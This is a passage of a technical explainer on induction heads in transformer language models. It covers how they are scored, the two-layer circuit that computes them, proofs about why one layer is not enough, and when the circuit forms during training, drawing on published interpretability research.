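# Induction heads: how a circuit forms inside a language model during training, and what its formation shows

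## What is an induction head?

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model will probably continue with "sat on the mat". Other verbs would also be grammatical, but the model favours "sat" because it came after "cat" earlier in the text, and induction heads carry that information forward. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, an induction head predicts B, whatever A and B are (A B … A → B). The cat example comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, the paper that made these heads widely known.

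Induction heads form during training, usually within a short early window. Engineers choose the model's architecture and its training objective, which is to predict the next piece of text, but they don't build the heads in.

### Transformers and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Certainty about the right token gives a loss of zero, and equal probability for every token in GPT-2's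 vocabulary gives a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each position in the text has a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as a code for the token at that position. Every layer adds something to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since later layers can read what earlier ones wrote. A standard layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

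An attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. One can think of the query as a search term, the key as a label and the value as the content behind the label. The head compares the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights. It then averages the values with those weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the residual stream at position *i*:

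$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and *W<sub>O</sub>* is the head's output matrix. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, and values and the output matrix determine what information it moves from there. An induction head must find the token after the earlier A and raise that token's probability. To find it, the head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes into each position information about the token just before it.

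Training starts from random weights. At each step the model predicts a batch of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss. To watch a structure form, researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and measure each one. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, saved 30 checkpoints over runs of one billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues had 200 for each of their small models but only 14 or 15 for each large one, so they could follow changes in the large models in much less detail. Runs also differ by random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. A result from one seed could be an accident of that run, so Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with two more seeds.

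### The discovery

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to reverse-engineer the simplest transformers they could train, which had at most two layers and no MLPs. They found a lot of crude copying in the one-layer models. In one such model, ten of the twelve heads tended to raise the probability of whatever token they attended to. But these heads relied only on which tokens plausibly follow which in general, and could not use information about how the current token had been used earlier in the same text.

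Some second-layer heads in the two-layer models did this. Elhage and colleagues tested them on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which they considered probably the hardest test available because knowledge of language doesn't help predict such a sequence. The heads still attended to the right places. They are called induction heads by analogy with inductive reasoning, because they predict that B will follow A again if it followed A before.

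Three months later, in March 2022, many of the same people published a follow-up. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed a single head and measured what changed. Induction heads formed in models of every size they studied, provided the model had more than one layer. Outside the group, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the paper's criterion to the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onward.

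Induction heads have since become the standard example of structure that emerges in training without anyone designing it. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes them, along with previous-token heads, as "canonical circuits" for this kind of copying. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them as a case study three times, once each for a model's features, circuits and training.

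Induction heads are a good example for studying how a circuit forms during training. The training objective contains nothing about copying, so the heads are a product of learning. Their rule is simple enough that a researcher can predict where a head should attend on any given text, then check. Their formation also coincides with a visible bump in the overall loss curve. Olsson and colleagues point out that most abilities people find interesting, such as arithmetic, would have far too small an effect on the loss to see there.

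### Scoring a head

The 2021 paper identified induction heads largely by analysing weights, which becomes much harder once a model has MLPs and many layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined them by behaviour instead. They call a head an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't merely be attending to words that would fit well next.

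Take a sequence of four random tokens, repeated once, with a start marker at position 0:

> start A B C D A B C D

At the second B, in position 6, an induction head should attend to C in position 3. In general, for a sequence of length *N* repeated once, the right target for position *i* in the second copy is position *i* − *N* + 1. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that lands there:

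$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} a_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

Versions differ in detail. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times. (The target is the tokens that followed the current one in earlier repeats, though their appendix mistakenly says "preceded".) *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens and leaves out the last position, which has no next token to predict.

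The previous-token score is the average attention from each position to the one before it. For a text of *n* tokens it is:

$$\text{previous token} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} a_{i,\,i-1}$$

Olsson and colleagues compute this score on ordinary text, but the formula works on any sequence. The two scores for idealised heads on the eight tokens above are as follows.

| Head | Prefix matching | Previous token |
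|---|---|---|
| Induction head that reads the start marker when it finds no match | 1 | 0 |
| Previous-token head | 0 | 1 |
| Head that always reads the start marker | 0 | 0 |
| Head that spreads its attention evenly | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The last row shows why real tests use longer sequences. When the repeated sequence has 50 tokens instead of four, a head that spreads its attention evenly gets a prefix-matching score of only about 0.014, so a high score is much stronger evidence of prefix matching. A two-token sequence would be worse than four, because in A B A B the token after the earlier A is also the token just before the current one, so the two scores can't distinguish an induction head from a previous-token head.

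Copying concerns a head's output, so attention weights alone don't reveal it. Olsson and colleagues take the head's direct contribution to every logit, subtract the mean and set negative values to zero. Call the result for token *t* *r<sub>t</sub>*. The score rests on a ratio:

$$\text{copying ratio} = \frac{r_{\text{attended token}}}{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{sequence}} r_t}$$

They then rescale the ratio to run from −1, where the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, where it raises only the logit of the token it attends to. Suppose that at the second B a head attends to C and, after the mean is subtracted, contributes 3 to C's logit, 0.5 each to A's and D's, and 0 to B's. The ratio before rescaling is 3/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 3/4.

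Heads fall on a continuum, so any count of induction heads depends on the threshold chosen. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a head only if it is above the 95th percentile on both scores. Because this threshold is relative, some heads will exceed it on each score even in a model that has learned no induction. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses only prefix matching, on the grounds that nearly all heads copy to some degree. The one-layer models support that choice, since they have many copying heads but no induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports 13 to 15 induction heads in each of its ordinary comparison models, on sequences of 128 tokens.

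### Two senses of in-context learning

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from their possible link to in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. The term has two meanings, which must be measured differently.

In the few-shot sense, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020, the prompt contains several solved examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new case. The measure is how often the model gets the new case right. In the later-token sense there is no task. A model usually predicts the 500th token of a document better than the 50th, because it has more text to go on, and the measure is how much better. Olsson and colleagues use this second sense and define an in-context-learning score over many documents:

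$$\text{in-context-learning score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

where *L<sub>k</sub>* is the average loss on the *k*th token. The score is negative when context helps. Once induction heads have formed it sits near −0.4 nats across their models, which they also quote with the sign reversed. In those terms, the model gives the right token roughly one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. They call the two positions somewhat arbitrary and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

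A repeated random sequence gives a far larger difference between late and early loss. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary, no model can average below 10.8 nats on the first copy, but a model that copies perfectly approaches zero on the second. Only the first token of the second copy stays unpredictable, because nothing before it shows that the sequence is about to repeat. The late-minus-early difference is then close to −10.8 nats. The difference is much smaller on ordinary text, because it seldom repeats itself exactly and much of it is predictable by other means.

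Because the score is a difference, it can improve when a model gets worse. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the heads that are *not* induction heads improved the score. Their explanation is that damaging ordinary prediction leaves more errors that context can help correct.

They preferred later-token loss because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, and they accept that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour. Evidence about later-token loss doesn't automatically apply to few-shot learning. Aoyama and colleagues note that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute few-shot learning to a different set of heads.

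### Random repeats and ordinary text

A high score on random tokens shows that a head can do induction, but not how much this helps the model on ordinary text, where the rule is sometimes wrong. Olsson and colleagues give an anecdotal example of induction helping at one token and hurting at another. They compared a model's losses on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after its induction heads formed. The model got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs throughout the passage. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times before.

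The strict rule also doesn't cover everything these heads do. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with an idealised version that attended only to exact A B … A matches and to the first token. This avoided about 65% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head entirely. Adding matches on two preceding tokens avoided another 10%. About a quarter of the head's contribution came from attention that these patterns don't describe.

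A low score on the test can also be misleading. Olsson and colleagues report that they forgot to put a start marker in front of their copying sequences, and that some heads which did match prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores as a result. A model can also repeat random sequences without the attention pattern the test measures. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained with a penalty on prefix matching. Their prefix-matching scores fell, but they still learned to repeat the sequences by reading the copied information from neighbouring positions.

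In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether models rely on the heads with high induction scores. They trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and some with short random copying exercises mixed in. The exercises raised induction scores. But when they removed the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, few-shot performance fell most, in relative terms, in the models trained only on natural text. They think the exercises spread induction over many redundant heads, while natural text concentrated it in a few that the model relied on. If so, a small drop in performance after removing a head could mean either that the model didn't use that head or that other heads were doing the same job.

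## How does the circuit compute its prediction?

An induction head's scores measure where it attends and what it copies, but not how it finds the right position. At the start of the computation, the position after the earlier A holds information about B but not about A, so a query for A can't match it. A head in an earlier layer first has to copy information about A to that position.

Take this text of nine tokens, in positions 0 to 8:

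> start C A B D E F G A

The circuit predicts B as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, the previous-token head attends from position 3 to position 2 and copies information about A into position 3. That position now holds both "this token is B" and "the token before it was A". The head does the same everywhere, so position 4 holds "the token before it was B".
2. The induction head computes its keys from the information about previous tokens. Position 3 gets a key for A, although the token there is B.
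3. At position 8, the induction head computes a query from the current token, A. The query matches the key at position 3, so most of the attention goes there.
4. The head's value at position 3 comes from the token itself, B. The head copies this to position 8, which raises B's logit.

Elhage and colleagues call the one-token shift of the keys the "central trick". When the current token hasn't appeared before, the induction heads they studied attend to the start marker. The value vector there is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

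*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the previous-token head as writing a remapped version of A's code into position 3, and the induction head learns to match A with this version. The remapping lets the head distinguish "the token before was A" from "this token is A".

If this account is right, the previous-token head should affect the prediction mainly through the induction head. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this in a small two-layer model by cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output while leaving the second layer's attention and values unchanged. Accuracy fell only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

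The evidence from larger models is less precise. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced three models' accuracy at continuing synthetic repeats. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing random heads did no harm. In OLMoE, it fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also reduced it to 1.3%. All three models were poor at the task to begin with, so these results support the dependence but don't measure it well.

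### The matrices behind a head

Queries and keys affect a head's output only through their dot products, and values only through the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues therefore combine a head's four weight matrices into two:

$$\text{score}_{i,j} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

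Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the residual stream at position *i*, and *W<sub>Q</sub>*, *W<sub>K</sub>* and *W<sub>V</sub>* compute the query, key and value from it. The *a<sub>i,j</sub>* are the attention weights, *W<sub>QK</sub>* is the query-key matrix and *W<sub>OV</sub>* is the output-value matrix. In most of Elhage and colleagues' models, both matrices are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64, so each head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream.

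K-composition is the use of one head's output in a later head's keys. Write *e<sub>A</sub>* for the code with which token A enters the model, and label the two heads' matrices "prev" and "ind". Leaving aside what other heads add, position 3 holds *e<sub>B</sub>* + *W<sub>OV</sub>*<sup>prev</sup>*e<sub>A</sub>* once the previous-token head has run. The induction head's score between the second A and position 3, before the division by √*d*, is then:

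$$e_A^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\left(e_B + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_A\right) = \underbrace{e_A^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, e_B}_{\text{A against B}} + \underbrace{e_A^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_A}_{\text{A against the token before B}}$$

The product *W<sub>QK</sub>*<sup>ind</sup>*W<sub>OV</sub>*<sup>prev</sup> expresses K-composition. For induction, it must give a high score when the current token matches the token before the key's position, whatever that token is, and a low score when they differ.

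To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues use the size of this product relative to the sizes of its factors:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} \rVert_F \,\lVert W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses it to measure composition between heads, and subtracts the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. In the paper's two-layer model, only one first-layer head, a previous-token head, seemed to compose with later heads. A later correction to the paper reports a bug in the code behind this result. The corrected figures still show strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last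 several tokens.

A large product shows that one head reads from another, but not that it matches identical tokens. Elhage and colleagues checked the matching through the product's eigenvalues, which are positive when tokens tend to match themselves. They checked copying in the same way, using the matrix that takes a token's code through *W<sub>OV</sub>*<sup>ind</sup> to the logits. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tests. They had selected these heads for the strength of their composition, which doesn't determine its sign, so the result supports the account. They don't consider the eigenvalue test a proof, because a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower some tokens' own logits.

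### A worked example

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, write out weights for the whole circuit by hand. In their simplified transformer, each position keeps its own token and the token before it in separate blocks. The induction head compares the current token with the previous-token block at every position and gives a score of β where they agree and 0 where they don't. In the nine-token text above, only position 3 comes after an A. With β = 6, its share of the attention is:

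$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 8} = \frac{403.4}{411.4} \approx 0.98$$

Suppose that full attention to B would add 5 to B's logit, and that the vocabulary has 50 tokens whose logits are otherwise all 0. The head then adds 5 × 0.98 ≈ 4.9, and B's probability is e<sup>4.9</sup>/(e<sup>4.9</sup> + 49) ≈ 0.73. Without the head it would be 1/50. The result depends heavily on how clear the match is:

| | Score of 6 | Score of 2 |
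|---|---|---|
| Attention to B | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Added to B's logit | 4.90 | 2.40 |
| Probability of B | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Loss if B comes next (nats) | 0.31 | 1.69 |

This ignores what the head copies from the other eight positions, which hardly matters when the score is 6. When the score is 2, those positions together get more than half of the attention. If the head copies every token equally well, the logits of the tokens at those positions also rise, and B's probability drops to about 0.17.

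A score of 6 is also enough only because the text is short. Among 2,048 positions, the same score would give B just 0.16 of the attention, and B would need a score of about 11.5 to keep its share at 0.98. The required score grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

If A has appeared twice before, followed once by B and once by C, the positions of B and C each get a score of 6 and just under half of the attention. The head then raises the logits of B and C by about 2.5 each. Some formal definitions of induction count only the latest occurrence of A, but a head that matches on tokens alone can't give that occurrence more attention than the earlier one.

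D'Angelo and colleagues are mainly interested in these intermediate cases. Their circuit can compare several preceding tokens at once, using one first-layer head for each. If every matching token counts equally, the predicted probability of token *b* is:

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_j e^{\beta m_j}\,[x_j = b]}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_j e^{\beta m_j}}$$

The sum runs over earlier positions *j*. Here *m<sub>j</sub>* is the number of tokens before *j* that agree with the current context, and [*x<sub>j</sub>* = *b*] is 1 if the token at *j* is *b* and 0 otherwise. |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary, and κ is the score of the start marker. With two preceding tokens and β = 3, no match has a weight of 1, a match on one token about 20, and a full match e<sup>6</sup> ≈ 403, so one full match counts as much as about 20 one-token matches.

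When β is very large, the circuit counts only exact matches, but at moderate β it also uses partial matches, which helps when exact ones are rare. The start marker adds the κ terms, which spread some probability evenly over the vocabulary and matter less as matches accumulate. Statisticians have long used both corrections when predicting words from counts. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences, and the models learned the attention patterns that the researchers' construction predicts.

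### Why one layer isn't enough

In a one-layer model, a head computes the key at B's position only from B and that position, so the key can't reflect which token came before B in this particular text.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this limitation in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a "none" symbol if there is no earlier occurrence. For a one-layer transformer with *h* heads, embedding dimension *m* and *p* bits of precision to solve the task on sequences of length *n* over a three-symbol alphabet, the product *hmp* must grow at least in proportion to *n* (*hmp* = Ω(*n*)). Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and a precision that grows only with log *n*, provided the alphabet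 has at most *n* symbols.

The proof uses a communication puzzle. Alice has a string of *k* bits and Bob has an index, and Bob must find out the bit at that index from a single message that Alice sends without knowing the index. She has to send at least *k* bits, because Bob might need any of them. Now put the bits into a sequence with a filler symbol before each one, and use a question mark as the filler before the bit Bob wants and again at the end. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 0 and index 3, the sequence is:

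> 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 0 ?

The correct output at the final question mark is 1, the bit after the earlier question mark, so a transformer that solves the induction task also solves the puzzle. But in a one-layer transformer, the keys and values at Alice's positions don't depend on where Bob put his question mark. The head's output is a weighted average, so Alice can add up her part of it in advance and send Bob the totals. These take about *mp* bits per head, or *hmp* in all. Since she needs to send at least *k* bits, and *k* is about half of *n*, *hmp* must grow with *n*.

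The theorem allows any computation on single positions before and after the attention layer, so it still holds if the model has an MLP. But it only describes how size must grow as the input gets longer, for models that never make a mistake. A one-layer model with 12 heads, a dimension of 768 and 16-bit numbers has *hmp* of about 147,000, far more than the 2,048-token context of Elhage and colleagues' models. So the theorem alone probably doesn't explain why their one-layer models learned no induction. The information missing from the keys is a more direct explanation.

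Two layers are enough, with a single head in each. Wang, E and colleagues prove in *How Transformers Implement Induction Heads* (2024) that such a model can approximate an induction head with error that doesn't depend on the length of the text. In their construction, the first layer uses only position to find the previous token, and the second uses only content to find the match. The residual stream has to be twice as wide as a token's code so that it can hold both the token and its predecessor. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to matches on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

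### Other ways to wire it

A model could also do induction through Q-composition, in which an earlier head's output shapes a later head's queries. In the nine-token text, an earlier head would attend from the second A to the first A and copy the first A's position, 2. The later head would turn this into a query for position 3, attend there and copy B. A matrix can add one to a position if the position codes are sine waves, because a shift by one is then a rotation.

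This route needs position codes in the residual stream, where a head can copy them, as in GPT-2. Elhage and colleagues' models add position information only when they compute queries and keys, and the rotary method common in newer models also keeps it out of the residual stream. To use this route, either kind of model would first have to work out positions some other way.

Another option is to change attention itself. Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, add to every key a multiple of its difference from the key before it, and do the same for queries:

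$$\hat{k}_j = k_j + \gamma\,(k_j - k_{j-1})$$

The key at B's position now contains some of A's key, so a single layer has the information it needs. The theorem of Sanford and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each key depends on only one token and its position. Olsson and colleagues had already mixed neighbouring keys to study when induction heads form, and *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) also modified attention so that one layer could do induction. In *Momentum Attention* (2026), a forerunner of the September paper, a one-layer model with such a change reached 83.4% on a recall task, compared with 1.2% without it.

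*Phase Space Attention* reports more mixed results. Very small one-layer models averaged 69% on induction over five seeds. Among the variants compared, changing only the keys scored 0.949, changing both keys and queries scored 0.811, and changing only the queries scored below chance. The standard account predicts this, since it is the keys that lack information about A. But when the task used random offsets, the unmodified model did best at every depth tested and reached 0.99 within 500 steps.

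### How real circuits depart from the ideal

Researchers at Redwood Research tested the standard account in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, using a two-layer model without MLPs. They fed the induction heads' queries, keys and values separately so they could replace any input the account treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the account were complete, these replacements would not raise the model's loss. On tokens where induction tends to be useful, the loss was 0.160 in the original model and 0.213 when the induction heads ran entirely on unrelated text. The table gives the share of this difference that each version of the model recovered.

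| What the induction heads could still use from the real text | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Values from the attended token's own code; queries and keys unrestricted | 90% |
| Keys from the previous token, through the previous-token head; queries and values unrestricted | 79% |
| Queries from the current token's own code; keys and values unrestricted | 51% |
| All three restrictions together | 35% |

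The account was weakest on queries. Three other first-layer heads attend mostly to copies of the current token, wherever they appear in the text. Every copy of a token has the same code in the first layer, so these heads in effect write a transformed version of the current token into its own position. The induction heads then use that version in their queries. They also use the last three tokens rather than one, which lets them respond more strongly to X A B … X A than to A B … A. With both additions, the account recovered 86%.

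Barez and colleagues describe the previous-token head and the induction head as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model. This is a fair explanation of how induction is possible, and Wang and colleagues' proof supports it, but it is much less adequate for describing everything a trained model's induction heads do with their inputs.

Larger models spread each role over several heads. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, mainly in early layers. It finds previous-token heads mainly in middle layers and induction heads from the middle to late layers. Three duplicate-token heads score far above the rest, but the scores of the other two kinds decline gradually.

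Different previous-token heads may each pass on different information about the previous token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that such heads read from largely different parts of the residual stream and mostly write to different parts too, though it calls this evidence weak. Their attention can also depend on more than position. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines a head that attends from "went" back to "John" and finds that this pattern depends strongly on weight components for names and for words that follow names. Removing those components suppressed the pattern.

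In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B directed their attention on passages from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to resting positions such as the start marker. Of the rest, only 1.7% went to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. Most heads mixed several operations, and the typical head's main operation accounted for just 23% of its attention outside the resting positions. Induction can still be important despite its low share, because a novel gives few opportunities for exact copying and a head may matter a great deal at the few tokens where it finds a match. The measurements also fit the idea of graded matching, since 101 of the 107 heads that responded clearly to a one-token match responded at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches.

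### Matching by meaning and copying whole words

So far, a match has meant the same token appearing twice. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They broke the residual stream down into features, which are directions that each tend to represent a recognisable piece of content, and calculated which pairs of features produced the attention scores.

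As in the familiar circuit, earlier heads write a "last token was Aunt" feature into the position of "Sally". But the later heads that attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" also respond to a feature for names of aunts and uncles, and to names in general. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, roughly 3–10% of all heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

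The same heads can match both exact tokens and meaning. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the text stops after the second "Mary", that token matches a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". The aunt-or-uncle features at those two positions also match each other, independently of the token match.

Heads can also differ in how much they copy. A rare word such as "waxwing" may take up three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing", and an ordinary induction head copies them one at a time. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy the whole word. They ran a model on a text in which such a word was about to repeat. They then took one head's output from just before the repeat and inserted it into a second run, in which random tokens replaced the first copy of the text. A head that copies single tokens would raise the probability of "w". They gave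 the name "concept induction heads" to those that raised the probability of "ax", the token after "w". These heads tend to attend to the last token of the word, where models usually gather information about its meaning, while token induction heads attend to the first.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the strongest heads of each kind in Llama-2-7b by replacing each head's output with its average. Without the concept heads, the model got worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. Either kind was enough for copying English words. Two of the three other models behaved similarly, but the results of removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

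With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Given a short Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8b rewrote it as an equivalent one-line expression.

The information that concept heads copy seems largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then output the Chinese word for "child". *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) builds on this work by summing the output-value matrices of the strongest concept heads and applying the sum to a model's internal vectors. Adding and subtracting the transformed word vectors gives sensible analogies of meaning, and the same procedure with token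 heads brings out how words are written.

The division between the two kinds isn't strict. In Llama-2-7b, the head with the third-highest score for copying single tokens also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a whole word.

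## When does the circuit form, and does it last?

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short window in training. In their models with more than one layer, this window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for the large models was about 1–2% of the way through training. They call what happens in this window the phase change.

Prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the window, and so did in-context learning, measured by loss on later tokens. Before the window, the models predicted the 500th token less than 0.15 nats better than the 50th. This gap then rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training, in both small and large models. Olsson and colleagues found this surprising, because most things in machine learning improve gradually with more training and larger models. They add that 0.4 nats may be a bigger achievement for a strong model,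 because it starts from better predictions.

Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, and the only exception is the bump that accompanies the phase change. This is also where the small models' loss first diverged from that of a one-layer model.

To compare the models' predictions in more detail, Olsson and colleagues took 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded every checkpoint's loss on each one. They treated each checkpoint's losses as a point in a 10,000-dimensional space and plotted the points along the first two principal components, the directions in which they vary most. The path each model traced during training turned sharply in the same window, except in one-layer models, which showed none of these changes.

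The window didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or other training settings, and some small models showed the same phase change on a different dataset. But all the other models were trained on the same tokens in the same order, so the shared timing is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. Olsson and colleagues also point out that a lot could change inside a model while its in-context-learning score stays constant.

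### Dates from public checkpoints

Later researchers have dated the circuit's formation in models that anyone can download. Pythia, a family of language models, has 154 published checkpoints for each model size. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) studied 22 checkpoints from each of two smaller Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Each Pythia training step covers about 2.1 million tokens.

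Li found no sign of the circuit in the first half a billion tokens. In both models, the head that would become the main previous-token head had a previous-token score of 0.37 at step 512, after about 1.1 billion tokens, and 0.95 at step 1,000, after about 2.1 billion. Within the same window, between 1 and 4 billion tokens, the models then developed prefix matching, K-composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads, and an advantage on the second copy of a repeated random sequence.

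We would expect this order, since induction heads depend on previous-token heads. But the evidence for it is coarse, because Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when most of the increase in the previous-token score occurred.

Before downloading any checkpoints, Li had also planned to test whether the head that would become the previous-token head could be recognised in advance from its query-key matrix. It couldn't, because the property that later distinguished this head appeared at the same time as its previous-token behaviour. At step 512, the head still ranked near the bottom on that property.

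Some previous-token heads develop after the induction heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* examines a 124-million-parameter model at checkpoints about 200 steps apart and dates each head by when its output began to vary strongly from one input to another. The five induction heads passed this mark between steps 800 and 1,000. Nine previous-token heads passed it between steps 800 and 4,600, at step 1,556 on average. A circuit can evidently start working while some of its previous-token heads are still developing.

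Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, gives dates for three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The last of these has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion of them on any one token. Xu's test texts have 256 tokens. Each contains a random pair A B once and ends with A, so an induction head should attend to B. A head's selectivity is its attention to B divided by its average attention to other positions, and a value of at least 50 makes it a strong induction head. This requires only about a sixth of the head's attention. (Xu's written formula divides by perfectly even attention instead, but that would limit the ratio to about 255, and some of the reported values are far higher.)

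| Model | Whole training run | Last sampled checkpoint with fewer than three strong heads | First with at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion tokens | 1.1 billion | 6.3 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 10 billion | 23 billion |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | none available | 20 billion |

The dates in the last column are upper limits, so Pythia 1B could have acquired its third strong head any time after 1.1 billion tokens. In a separate check of background noise, Xu examined the same model at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and found a head with a selectivity of 125. The circuit in Pythia 1B therefore probably began to form at about the same time as in Li's two smaller models.

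OLMoE's date is even less informative, because its first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has at least five strong heads. They could have formed at any point before then.

Of the three models, only OLMo has some evidence of a later date, because Xu sampled it at 2 and 10 billion tokens and found fewer than three strong heads. But three strong heads is a stricter requirement than a first sign of induction, and Xu dates the first one to 2 billion tokens in one passage and about 10 billion in another. The models also differ in training data and architecture, so even exact dates wouldn't show why one circuit formed later than another.

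### Do the same heads stay in the circuit?

A circuit can last in two independent senses. The model can keep its ability to continue repeated patterns, and the same heads can keep providing that ability.

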